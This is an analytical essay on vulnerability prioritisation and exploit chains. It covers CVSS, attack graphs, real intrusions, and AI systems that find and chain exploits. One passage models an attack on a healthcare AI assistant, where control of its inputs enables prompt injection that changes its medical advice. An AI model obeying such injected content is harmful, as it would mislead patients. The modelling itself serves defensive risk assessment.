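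The journal version, *k-Zero Day Safety* (2013), gives an example with two machines that have no known flaws. Outsiders can connect to the first machine but not the second, and both run the same remote-login program. An attacker could take over the second machine with one unknown flaw in that program, using it on the first machine and then again on the second, so *k* is 1. If the first machine accepts logins only from approved addresses, the attacker needs at least two different flaws and *k* rises to 2, although a scanner would find nothing wrong with either arrangement.

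If AI makes unknown flaws easier to find, networks need a higher *k* to stay equally safe. If an attacker's chance of having any particular unknown flaw rises from 1% to 10%, and these chances are independent, a path that requires one such flaw also becomes ten times as likely to succeed. The defender would have to make the attacker find two flaws to bring the chance back to 1%. Wang and colleagues anticipated this when they wrote that *k* should be larger when more zero-day flaws are available.

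Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues point out in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that computing the measure's exact value is intractable and that the original method assumes a complete attack graph. The measure also counts every unknown flaw equally, although a heavily tested login program is presumably harder to break than an obscure one. Because it compares network designs rather than known flaws, it can help a company decide whether to separate two machines but not which of this week's patches to install first.

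### Path scores proposed in 2026

Several recent proposals try to turn all this into a score that a security team could use instead of CVSS or alongside it. Truong starts from premises very close to those of Stephens and proposes a framework that would add two dimensions to CVSS, "chainability" and AI exploitability, and would also score the severity of whole attack paths. The abstract describes the framework's components but reports no test of them.

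Chainability is hard to score for a single flaw because it depends on which other flaws are present. In the invented example, B is dangerous because A and D provide the foothold it requires, and in a company without those two flaws it might be harmless. A universal chainability value would not reflect this difference, much as a base score does not. A rating for AI exploitability could become outdated with each new model.

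*Thinking in Graphs* (2026), a paper on AI agents for penetration testing, keeps the CVSS score and adds bonuses for the shortest path from the flaw to an important asset:

chain score = CVSS score + 2.0 if the path reaches the asset + 0.6 for each high-risk step + 0.3 for each medium-risk step

A total of 9.0 or more counts as critical. The paper sets a large bonus for reaching an asset so that it would dominate the ranking, but the bonus is too small to do so in the invented example. Even if A and B both count as medium-risk steps, A scores 5.3 + 2.0 + 0.6 = 7.9. C gets no bonus and keeps its 9.3, so the team would still repair C first unless the bonus for reaching the asset exceeded 3.4. Each additional risky step also raises the score, although a longer path is usually harder for the attacker.

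Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, offer a more developed method based on attack-defence trees. An attack-defence tree has the attacker's goal at the top, the steps that lead to it below, and defences attached to the steps they make harder. The method takes four metrics from CVSS version 3.1 and multiplies their standard weights to measure how easy each step is:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

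The method uses the easiest step when the attacker has a choice and the hardest when the attacker must complete several. It then adds the impact of the goal once to get a score out of 10.

The most serious problem with FIRST's rule for chains is that it gives a chain of low-impact links at most 6.9, even if the chain ends in full control. Nagaraja and Bahsi's method solves this by counting impact only at the goal, so the same chain could reach 9.8.

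When the hardest step sets the score, a chain of ten easy steps scores the same as one easy step, whereas multiplying probabilities would give the ten-step chain a much lower chance of success. Scoring by the hardest step probably exaggerates the danger of long chains when the attacker is human. It may be more accurate for an AI agent that can easily repeat tedious work, since the hardest barrier could matter more than the number of steps.

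Nagaraja and Bahsi tried the method on a model of an AI assistant for healthcare. In one path, the attacker gains control of what the assistant reads, then uses prompt injection to change its medical advice. The attacker can gain that control in five ways. The easiest, infecting a user's computer, has an exploitability of 3.89, the same as the prompt injection. The whole path scores 7.5, which is high.

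In the model, one defence can do little to lower a path's score when the attacker has alternatives. Strong multi-factor authentication makes stealing a user's account much harder, lowering that step from 2.84 to 1.23, but the path still scores 7.5 because the attacker can infect a computer instead. Better protection for users' computers lowers that entry to 2.22. The easiest remaining entries are then at 2.84, and the path's score falls to 6.5 by the method's formula.

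The method rates the main attack step as complex if most of the ways in are complex or if there is a tie, which seems to be a mistake. Nagaraja and Bahsi call treating a tie as complex conservative, but it lowers the score. Suppose there is one easy way in, with an exploitability of 2.8, and the main attack step has about the same value. Adding a second, more complex way in creates a tie, which cuts the value for the main step, and therefore for the path, to about 1.6. The system now looks safer even though the attacker has gained an option. The method could avoid this by basing the difficulty on the way in that the attacker would choose.

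The healthcare scores are calculated without observing attacks. The metric values for each step come from a similar published flaw or, where none exists, from an analogy with another kind of flaw, so designers can compare defences before anyone has built the system. But a path score can be no more accurate than the CVSS estimates it uses for how easily an attacker can take each step.

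## Whether real intrusions run through low-scored flaws

A team that fixes flaws in order of severity can break an exploit chain by accident if at least one flaw in the chain scores high. The four positions' first factual disagreement is about how often real chains include such a flaw. Attackers certainly use low-scored flaws, but in the best-documented recent chains they used them alongside serious ones.

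### The Palo Alto Networks attacks of 2024

In November 2024, attackers broke into Palo Alto Networks firewalls through two flaws in the web page administrators use to manage them. The first, CVE-2024-0012, let anyone who could reach that page become an administrator. The second, CVE-2024-9474, let an administrator act as root, the account with total control of the machine. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2024-0012 PAN-OS* cites the second flaw as an example of one an attacker could exploit after the first, and Cybersecurity Help's *#VU100596 Improper authentication in Palo Alto PAN-OS* (2024) confirms that attackers used the two together. Positive Technologies' *Palo Alto Networks · Pan-Os · CVE-2024-0012* repeats a report of more than 2,000 hacked firewalls.

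| | CVE-2024-0012 | CVE-2024-9474 |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs first | None | Administrator |
| What the attacker gains | Administrator's powers | Root |
| Vendor's score, CVSS 4.0 | 9.3 (critical) | 6.9 (medium) |
| Score under CVSS 3.1 | 9.8 (critical) | 7.2 (high) |
| Vendor's score if few addresses can reach the page | 5.9 (medium) | 5.9 (medium) |
| Vendor's suggested urgency | Highest | Highest |

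The version 4.0 scores come from the vendor's two advisories. The version 3.1 score of 9.8 follows from the National Vulnerability Database's vector, which Akaoma's *CVE-2024-0012 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2024) reproduces. The version 3.1 score of 7.2 appears in James Brine's *CVE-2024-9474 Information*.

Critics of CVSS can cite the 6.9 score, because a company that sets deadlines only for flaws scored 7.0 or above would have had no deadline for the flaw that gave attackers root. The same flaw falls just inside the high band under version 3.1, because its vector there includes high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the 6.9 score, the vendor counted only a loss of integrity, presumably because an administrator can already read the device's data and shut it down.

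Evidence of attacks could not raise the 6.9 either. The base score already assumes that attackers are using the flaw, so Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2024-9474 PAN-OS* gives 6.9 both with and without threat information. The same advisory rates the flaw's urgency as "highest", but urgency is a supplemental metric and does not change the score. Someone who sorted a spreadsheet by score without reading the whole advisory would therefore have missed the warning to hurry.

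Defenders of CVSS can point out that fixing the flaw scored 9.3 breaks the chain, because an outsider without an administrator's password can't use the 6.9 flaw without first gaining access through the 9.3. For version 10.2 of the firewall software and later, the vendor fixed both flaws in the same releases, so customers who updated because of the 9.3 also removed the 6.9. Only version 10.1 had the 6.9 flaw without the 9.3, and an attacker there would have needed some other way to become an administrator.

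I think this example favours the defenders, but less strongly than it first appears, because attackers had a head start. According to a timeline from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre, the vendor raised the severity of its warning on 14 November, then published the flaw under a CVE number, with a fix, on 18 November. It had raised the severity because it had seen attacks, and customers had no fix to install for at least four days after that. They could still limit the management page to trusted internal addresses, which the vendor had long recommended and which lowers both scores to 5.9. A list of CVE numbers sorted by score would not have included this configuration change.

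Under FIRST's rule for scoring chains, the pair gets the same vector as the first flaw alone, and the same 9.3 score, because the first flaw already has the least restrictive value for every exploitability metric and is rated at least as high as the second for each kind of loss. But CISA's 2026 decision table would treat the two flaws alike, because the vendor marks both as not automatable and both give an attacker sweeping control. On a firewall whose management page faced the internet, a fix for each flaw would be due within 14 days, or within three days once KEV listed it. The rules at the time were looser. According to GCVE, a public vulnerability database that copies CISA's entries, CISA listed the second flaw on 18 November 2024, gave agencies three weeks to fix it, and recorded that ransomware gangs had used it.

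### Low-scored flaws that attackers used in autumn 2026

On 28 October 2026, CISA added a flaw with a score of only 2.7 to KEV. CVE-2026-41709 affects VMware's ESX (also called ESXi), which runs many virtual machines on one physical server. VMware's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-41709* (2026), says a malicious administrator could perform certain operations without the system logging them. *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found a China-linked espionage group, which it calls Warp Panda, had used the flaw to hide its activity. *Chinese Hackers Quietly Used Low-Severity ESXi Logging Flaw as Zero-Day* (Arghire, 2026) stresses that the attacker must already have administrative privileges.

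The score is a defensible description of the flaw, since someone who already controls the server gains only the ability to leave fewer records. But for a company trying to find a spy in its network, losing those records could matter more than most critical flaws.

The case is nevertheless poor evidence against sorting by severity. The latest intrusion in which CrowdStrike saw the flaw used was in early 2026, and Broadcom, which owns VMware, didn't release a fix until July, so no ranking could have led defenders to patch it in time. The flaw also doesn't fit the usual definition of a link, since it gives the attacker nothing that the next step requires. An attack graph that assumes monotonicity would rank it last as well, because such a graph doesn't account for the value of catching intruders. A graph that included the chance of detection, as Sheyner and colleagues' did, could show the flaw's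 importance.

The other low score came two days later. CVE-2026-118527, a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access product Connect Secure, scores 4.3, according to *This week's exploited flaws scored low on CVSS* (Alum, 2026). On its own, it lets a logged-in user write a file. Attackers used it between a flaw that bypassed the login and one that gave root access. This is a much better example of what critics fear, because the attackers needed the 4.3 flaw to get from one serious flaw to the other. But the chain began with a login bypass, a kind of flaw that usually scores high, as it did at Palo Alto Networks. A team that fixed the bypass in time would have stopped outsiders from reaching the 4.3 flaw this way.

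Alum, who writes for the monitoring company Suriq, goes further and argues that the week's attacks were almost the opposite of what the scores would suggest. Of five flaws that attackers were exploiting or probing, four had a low score, a vendor's rating of "low" or no score. Two flaws with scores of 9.8 had no reported attacks.

The count uses a generous definition of "low-scored". It includes a WordPress flaw that WordPress rates low but the security company Wordfence scores 8.1, a Drupal Commerce flaw that nobody had scored, and the flaw scored 4.3, which is in the medium band. The fifth flaw scored 9.8, and ransomware attackers were using it two years after its fix. Alum's chart covers only flaws that Suriq had written about, and it leaves out a Linux flaw that CISA added to KEV on the same day as the ESX flaw. A week of news is enough to establish that low-scored flaws matter, but not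 to estimate how often they do.

That Linux flaw, CVE-2026-46300 or "Fragnesia", illustrates a different reason to repair later links. It lets someone with a foothold on a machine take over that machine. CISA noted that attackers could chain it with two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, to run commands as root. Zorz reports a claim by the security company Dream that a China-linked group used this chain in an AI-assisted campaign that took over 25 firewalls and extracted credentials from the servers that manage company accounts. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) describes both PHP flaws as critical, so this chain also had high-scored links.

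The timing supports the critics. Fragnesia had been public since May, and the PHP fixes came out in October. When a new entry flaw appears, defenders have to race attackers to close it, but they may have had months to fix the later flaws in the chain. A company that had repaired Fragnesia over the summer would have blocked that route to root even if it was late with PHP. Sorting by severity can achieve this only if the later flaw scores high enough to be repaired before anyone knows which flaw will precede it.

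Attackers also kept using high-scored flaws in the same period. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Newly Patched VMware vCenter Flaw Exploited as Zero-Day by Chinese APT* that in November a China-linked espionage group used a critical login bypass in vCenter, VMware's software for managing virtual servers, before a patch existed. Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0009* (2026) scores the five flaws fixed at that time between 6.7 and 9.8.

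### Severity and chaining in the exploitation data

KEV alone can't show whether real intrusions use low-scored flaws. Its entry for the second Palo Alto flaw gives the product name, a description, a due date and the flaw's use in ransomware attacks. The entry doesn't include a severity score or list the other flaws that attackers combined with this one. Anyone can add scores by matching the CVE numbers to another database. Counting chains is harder because CISA mentions them only in passing, as it did with Fragnesia.

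The test by Shimizu and Hashimoto gives a rough idea of the spread of scores. Their method discarded every flaw scored below 7.0 and still caught more than 85% of the flaws that attackers had exploited. So fewer than 15% of the exploited flaws in their sample can have scored below 7.0, although such flaws made up about 43% of all flaws. It follows that a flaw scored 7.0 or above was at least four times as likely to be exploited:

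(0.85 / 0.57) / (0.15 / 0.43) ≈ 4.3

Severity is therefore a real signal, though an inefficient one.

With the same share, both sides could be partly right about chains. If a chain has three links, and each independently has a 15% chance of scoring below 7.0, then about 39% of such chains would have at least one link below 7.0 (1 − 0.85³), but only about 0.3% would have all three below it (0.15³).

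Later links probably score lower than this. If the first link keeps its 15% chance of scoring below 7.0 but the other two have a 50% chance each, about 79% of chains include at least one link below 7.0, but fewer than 4% consist only of such links. The chains are invented, and real links are not independent, but the result shows why a list of low-scored flaws in real attacks does not refute severity ranking. Critics need to show that the *first* link often scores low, or that defenders often fail to repair it in time.

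### What Google and Amazon saw attackers do with AI

Attackers' use of AI could change these proportions by making chains of minor flaws worth building. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents share the work of an attack. Google calls this a "critical inflection point" (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*).

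Google found a program called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the program watched for patches to popular web applications and wrote and ran exploits for the repaired flaws without human involvement. Two months earlier, Google had said that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks deployed against real targets.

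Google found the program, its connections to several language models, and stolen data on the same server. The server also held ordinary tools for guessing passwords, so some or all of the data could have come from attacks that did not use AI-written exploits. Google inferred from the victims' data that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. It also believes, but has not shown, that attackers may find it more efficient to use AI to exploit patched flaws than to search for unknown ones.

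None of this is evidence of chaining. As Riley describes it, exploit_agent worked from one patch at a time, so it is a reason to install updates quickly. The closest example in the findings is a pair of flaws in PaperCut's print management servers, which attackers used together in late August, before a fix existed. After disclosure, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Another campaign, which reached hundreds of organisations, began four days after disclosure. Investigators believe its operators also used language models to build their exploits, but this is an inference.

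GreyNoise, which tracked the campaign, found that the attackers in one of those organisations went from a foothold to domain administrator within minutes, giving them control over the company's Windows accounts. Riley does not list the steps in between. If the attackers used stolen credentials or excessive permissions, no CVSS score would have covered those steps.

Google also saw an intruder use Cairn, an open framework for AI agents, against the US aerospace sector, and another group use a customised platform to scan organisations across Asia. According to Riley, the agents automated separate steps of these intrusions. They also left conspicuous traces, which makes them easier to detect for now.

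Amazon's account of Cairn is more detailed. Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, describes a campaign against East Asian universities that began on 8 September. A China-linked operator gave the agents a list of addresses and a goal, then left them to work. At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours on a poorly protected server and related services. They used a flaw in one service to map part of the internal network, but could not get any further. They then tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations, also without success.

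The agents finally got in through a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging application, and later gained root access. The human operator stepped in for one session and gave them a route into a second university. Amazon believes, but did not directly observe, that the attacker had opened that route with the same flaw.

This intrusion doesn't match either side's usual account. The agents had plenty of time and several weaknesses to combine, but combining them failed. Exploiting one serious flaw worked instead, and no repair queue could have listed that flaw because it had no CVE number or score. A single failed attempt can't show that AI agents are bad at chaining, but it does show that abundant automated effort is not enough when the available weaknesses don't connect.

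### The steady 1.4%

VulnCheck found that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has so far stayed near 1.4%, even as the number of recorded flaws more than doubled (reported in Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). If AI had made large numbers of neglected flaws useful to attackers, that share might be expected to grow.

Although the exploited share held steady at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from about 670 of the 48,171 flaws recorded in 2025 to about 1,400 of the first 100,000 recorded in 2026. Defenders have to find these among about twice as many flaws that nobody exploits. The 2026 figure may still rise, because attackers have had only weeks to use the flaws recorded in the autumn.

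The 1.4% figure counts each flaw once, whether attackers used it in one intrusion or a thousand, alone or with others, so it doesn't measure chaining. An AI agent could combine the same fifty flaws in a new way for every victim without changing the figure. The figure is good evidence that most flaws can still wait, but it doesn't show which of the rest an attacker will need in a chain.

### Links that the records leave out

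Investigators rarely recover a whole chain. Warp Panda's use of the ESX flaw is an extreme case, since it was meant to stop the system from recording the group's actions. Even a complete list of the CVE numbers in that group's attacks would leave out some of its steps. According to CrowdStrike, the group also entered Microsoft 365 accounts with stolen session tokens, which prove that a user has already logged in, and sometimes registered its own device for multi-factor authentication. Those steps have no CVE numbers, so they appear in neither KEV nor VulnCheck's percentage.

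The evidence on AI attackers is also biased toward careless operators. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and Amazon learned about the university attacks from a copy of Cairn that anyone could open without a password. Investigators would know less about more careful operators, who may behave differently.

Two other biases skew the severity figures in opposite directions. Sensors mostly record attacks on public-facing systems, which makes high-scored first links look more common than they are. Journalists and vendors have reason to publicise an exploited 2.7 because it is more surprising than another exploited 9.8, which can make low-scored flaws look more common than they are. Researchers could correct for both biases with a sample of intrusions that lists every step in order, including stolen credentials and misconfigurations.

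## What AI systems have chained on a single machine

Laboratory testers know every flaw they used, so their results don't have the gaps found in intrusion records. Since April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and several security companies have published results in which AI systems took over a single machine or program. Some of these attacks joined as many as five flaws, and the fastest took far less human work than such chains used to. Where the flaws in a chain have published severity ratings, those ratings are high or critical. The results therefore show that AI systems can help build chains, but they don't show that AI systems can build them from flaws that a team sorting by severity would fix last.

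### Chains on fully defended systems

On a hardened system, each defence blocks a different part of an attack, so a single flaw usually gets an attacker past only one of them. In early 2026, Claude wrote an exploit for a flaw in Firefox, but the exploit worked only in a test environment without some of the usual defences. Anthropic noted that Claude was not yet writing full exploit chains.

By April, Mythos Preview was chaining flaws into exploits. Carlini and colleagues describe nearly a dozen in which the model chained two, three and sometimes four flaws in the Linux kernel to gain root access. It also wrote a browser exploit that chained four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. All the defences were on in these tests.

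In the same month, the model found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them. Anthropic's models overcame those defences in about six months. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published in October, describes five attacks by an unreleased research model. One lets an attacker run commands as root on a Linux server without logging in or relying on a user to do anything. It works only if the server accepts connections over a protocol called multipath TCP, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026), and a fix came out on 15 October.

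Anthropic calls all five attacks chains, but two of them may each use only one flaw. The Hacker News lists only one CVE number for the Linux attack and one for an attack that crashes Windows servers, whereas the attack on Chrome used four separate flaws in turn. If the Linux attack did use only one flaw, it is a large advance in exploiting single flaws but provides no new evidence about chaining.

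Models can also combine errors too closely connected to count as separate flaws. In the operating system OpenBSD, Mythos Preview found a way for a stranger to crash a machine over the network, using two errors that had gone unnoticed for up to 27 years. The first was usually harmless, and the second was normally impossible to reach. Under the CVE Program's rules, an error that can occur only because of another shares the other's CVE number, so this pair would probably get one number and one score for the combined effect. CVSS can therefore cover this kind of combination if somebody notices it.

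### How much people helped

People did much of the work in the early browser attacks. In April, Mohan Pedhapati of the security company Hacktron used Claude Opus to attack the chat program Discord's built-in copy of Chrome, which was nine major versions out of date. Hacktron's *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit* puts the cost at $2,283 in API fees. The work took a week, and Pedhapati spent about 20 hours of it getting the model out of dead ends. Three months later, Pedhapati reported in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* that a newer OpenAI model needed only "limited nudges" to take over the part of a recent version of Chrome that displays web pages.

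Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a longer Chrome chain of five flaws. Its builders used several AI tools but still needed three months of part-time work, finishing in early June.

In August, the security company XBOW used GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercially available model, to build a three-flaw chain in six days. The chain ran code on a Windows computer as soon as the user loaded a web page. XBOW paid about $40,000 in API charges. Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, says that such a chain used to take a team of four six to nine months.

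The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and developed the separate stages of the attack. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, challenged the agents' results, redirected their searches and decided which parts to join, which is a large part of chaining. The result is therefore strong evidence that AI reduces the labour of building a chain, but weaker evidence that it replaces the expert who works out how the flaws fit together.

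The six days also exclude a lot of preparation. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that XBOW set itself the challenge in January and took two months to complete its first full chain. The $40,000 in API charges doesn't include that earlier work or salaries. Even so, Google paid a $250,000 reward for the chain, more than six times the API charges. An attacker could also spread the cost over many victims, because a browser chain works against anyone running the same vulnerable version.

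Google already knew about one of the flaws that XBOW had planned to use, but XBOW had prepared alternatives, so it replaced that flaw and kept the rest of the chain. This matters for path-based prioritisation because agents that search for flaws in parallel make such substitutes easier to collect, so repairing one link is less likely to break a chain.

Anthropic's tests needed less human help, though it is hard to say how much less. In April, Mythos Preview found and chained the first flaws in several browsers without help after the initial prompt. Staff then worked with the model to make the attacks more severe, in one case until a web page could write directly to the operating system's kernel. Anthropic says its October attacks took "little human involvement", but The Hacker News notes that the company doesn't break down what people did at each step.

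### Faster exploits for single flaws

Several of the most striking results involve little or no chaining. In June, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel that had become public in January and February, after the model's training data ended. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reports that the first working Windows exploit took 31 minutes and the longest about 5.7 hours. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. The article doesn't mention chaining, so the test is evidence only of how quickly the model can produce exploits.

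In the largest run, in mid-October, OpenAI's agents examined the Linux kernel with an unreleased model specialised in security. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the agents found 948 flaws that let an ordinary user gain root, and that finding them and producing candidate patches cost $1.2 million. The agents confirmed 1,724 of 2,308 suspected flaws by reproducing them within 30 hours, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). Human researchers then reviewed the exploit, the patch and the proposed severity before reporting a flaw to Linux's maintainers. In June, OpenAI had announced only 24 exploits of this kind.

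OpenAI's total of 948 is a count of flaws rather than exploit chains. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) describes them as distinct flaws with working exploits, which suggests that each exploit relied mainly on one flaw. Some exploits may also have used one of the 291 information leaks that the agents found in the same run. Not all of the flaws were new. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already discussing a third of them publicly.

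In April, Carlini and colleagues had run a smaller test on known Linux flaws. Mythos Preview chose the 40 most promising flaws from a list of 100 and tried to gain root access with each, combining it with others if necessary. The table compares the four sets of flaws.

| Flaws | Number tried | Working exploits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Linux flaws (April) | 40 | More than 20 | Over 50% |
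| Windows kernel flaws (June) | 21 | 8 | 38% |
| Firefox patches (June) | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Linux flaws confirmed by OpenAI's agents (October) | 1,724 | 948 | 55% |

The first share is inflated because the model had already discarded 60 flaws. But all four shares are far above 1.4%, the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit. The tests covered kernels and a browser, where flaws are often serious, so these shares would not apply to every CVE. Still, the gap is a problem for anyone who, like Stephens, wants to rank flaws by proof that they are exploitable. If an AI system can prove that about half the flaws in a kernel are exploitable, the team will still have a long queue and will need another way to sort it.

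The tests also weaken the case for one of the adjustments that CVSS's defenders recommend, which lowers a flaw's score when nobody has reported attacks. In FIRST's worked example, this adjustment was enough to move a flaw from high to medium. That made sense when writing an exploit took an expert several weeks. If an attacker can privately produce one in an afternoon for $2,000, the absence of known attacks is weaker evidence that patching can wait.

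The average cost per exploit is only a rough guide to what an attacker would pay. OpenAI's average was about $1,280, but an attacker who wants root on one Linux machine needs only one exploit, not 948, and could stop much sooner. But searches can also fail. Carlini and colleagues found their OpenBSD crash in a run that cost less than $50, but they could not have known in advance which of a thousand runs would succeed, and the whole search cost almost $20,000.

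### How severe the flaws were

Two of the three XBOW flaws have CVE numbers, and The Hacker News reports that both are rated high severity. The third has no confirmed public CVE number. Anthropic's October work on Chrome led to CVE numbers for 62 flaws, all rated high or critical, presumably including the four in its chain. One of those four only let the attacker read protected memory, so one would expect it to score low, but if it was among the 62, it was rated at least high. The ratings are probably Google's own, which use the same names as the CVSS bands but define them differently.

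So neither Chrome chain shows minor flaws adding up to a serious attack. When the attackers' chain was ready, these flaws were not yet public and had no scores, so no repair queue would have contained them. Chrome also installs its own updates, so most users only have to restart it and never choose which flaw to repair first. The results are more relevant to k-zero-day safety, which assumes that an attacker is unlikely to have several unknown flaws at once. XBOW had three for Chrome within six days, as well as spares.

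OpenAI's Linux flaws are a different case, because an organisation with many servers does have to schedule kernel updates. A flaw that gives an ordinary local account root access matches the local flaw in FIRST's example, which scores 8.5. If exploiting it also required winning a race condition, it would score 7.3. Both scores are high, so a team sorting by severity would reach the flaw fairly early.

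CISA's decision table could rate the same flaw as much less urgent, and on an internal server might let the repair wait for the next system upgrade. OpenAI's run is therefore a bigger problem for some proposed replacements for CVSS than for CVSS itself. The run also makes ranking the 948 flaws against each other rather pointless, since an attacker who loses one has hundreds more. Defenders would do better to install kernel updates that fix many flaws at once and to limit who can get an account on the machine.

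The Linux chains from April come closest to what critics of CVSS describe. They combined flaws that were of little use separately, including some that only leaked information. A leak that causes only a low loss of confidentiality can't score above medium. But Carlini and colleagues withheld most of the details because the flaws were unpatched or only recently patched, and they published no scores for the individual flaws. A flaw that lets a user alter kernel memory could well have scored high, and a team sorting by severity would then have fixed at least one flaw in the chain early.

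Building an exploit can also reveal that a flaw's first rating was wrong. An automated testing tool had reported one of the known Linux flaws in the April test and classified it as a way to read memory. The flaw also let an attacker change memory, and Mythos Preview used it to gain root. An analyst who relied on the tool's description would have counted a loss of confidentiality but missed the loss of integrity. In another case, Anthropic's staff thought that a defence in the operating system FreeBSD might make a flaw unexploitable, but the model then used the flaw to take over the machine. CVSS scores can be corrected in such cases without a new rule for chains, as long as somebody runs the test and updates the vector.

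### Can the model rate severity itself?

Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview's severity ratings with those of security contractors Anthropic had hired to check the model's findings. The ratings matched exactly in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level of each other in 98%.

This is a good result, but the 198 reports were not a random sample, because Anthropic sends its most severe findings for human review. Two raters will agree more often if most of the flaws belong in the top two levels. The contractors were also checking reports that the model had written, which may have influenced them. Anthropic still used the figure to estimate that, if the agreement held for the rest of its findings, it had found more than a thousand additional critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

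The figure also covers only flaws rated one at a time. A model could rate every flaw in a chain correctly, and its ratings could still fail to show what an attacker could do by combining them. To test that, researchers would need the model and the contractors to rate the same chains.

### The sceptics' case

Shortly after Anthropic's April announcement, Brian Martin, who has long worked on vulnerability databases, criticized it in jericho.blog's *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* (2026). He objects that Anthropic never named the scoring system behind its ratings. The same flaw can be medium in version 2 of CVSS and critical in version 3, so "high" means little without a version. He adds that an error of even one level is large. This is fair, because a drop from high to medium can remove a repair deadline. Human analysts often disagree on ratings too, as the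 survey by Wunder and colleagues found, but their disagreement doesn't justify omitting the scale.

Martin also cites a Tom's Hardware article in which Jon Martindale complained that Anthropic's claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. Outsiders could check very little at the time. Anthropic had published cryptographic fingerprints of its unreleased reports, which could later prove that the reports existed in April but not that they were correct.

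Martin wrote of the Linux chains, "If this is true, that is impressive," but he wanted several real-world examples before being in awe. Later evidence has largely met that demand. Google confirmed all three of XBOW's flaws and paid for the chain, which is better evidence than a developer's description of its own model. Google and Apple have also credited Anthropic and Claude with specific discoveries in the October work. But all of these chains came from laboratories, and XBOW says nobody used its flaws against Chrome users.

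Another of Martin's objections now looks weaker. He argued that the remotely triggerable Linux flaws were not vulnerabilities because Mythos Preview had failed to get past the kernel's other defences. Six months later, a newer Anthropic model gained root on Linux remotely. It may have used a different flaw, but its success showed that the failed attempt in April did not prove such flaws harmless. The objection also fits badly with chaining, because a flaw that achieves nothing alone may complete an attack when combined with others. If maintainers dismissed every bug that one model could not exploit, they would leave some of those flaws unfixed.

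Martin worried less about chains than about the work that follows discovery, such as checking reports, assigning CVE numbers and adding scores, which he thought was the real bottleneck. More than 32,000 flaws were already waiting for analysis at the National Vulnerability Database, and he predicted that even a 25% increase in disclosures would do organisations as much harm as good. Google counted more than twice as many disclosures in August 2026 as in January, according to The Hacker News, and NIST no longer tries to score every CVE. Nobody has measured whether the increase did as much harm as good, but he was right about the bottleneck. Path-based prioritisation is more exposed to this bottleneck than severity ranking, because building an attack graph requires knowing which products a flaw affects, what access it requires and what access it gives.

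## What automated penetration tests have achieved across whole networks

An attacker who takes over one machine usually wants something on another. The links between machines are often passwords and settings that have no severity score, so tests on a single machine leave them out. Researchers can study these links with penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses. They run these tests on live networks or on simulated ones called cyber ranges. In late 2026, AI systems broke into a well-secured range that had no planted weaknesses, although nobody was defending it.

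### A live university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with ten human professionals on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The Stanford-led team paid each professional $2,000 and gave them a student-level account and up to ten hours to look for flaws. The team also built an AI system called ARTEMIS and ran two versions of it for 16 hours each, but counted only the first ten hours of each run.

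| | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Total score | API cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | – |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| Median professional | 6.5 | 6.5 | 59.0 | – |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |

The stronger version of ARTEMIS came second overall. But the two versions together submitted seven false findings out of 22, compared with two out of 71 for the professionals. In one case, ARTEMIS misclassified failed logins as successful.

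The study's abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 version did slightly worse than the median professional, and the version that came second cost about as much as a professional's salary. The participants in the study, though, earned about $200 an hour if they worked for ten hours. The API costs don't include pay for the researcher who watched each agent throughout, ready to stop it.

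The study is weak evidence about chaining because it scores each finding separately and adds up the points. Each finding earns points for technical complexity and for severity, with severity points ranging from 8 for a critical finding to 1 for an informational one. Stephens' three minor findings would earn 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 severity points if reported separately and 8 if reported as a single critical finding, so recognising how they fit together would add only two severity points.

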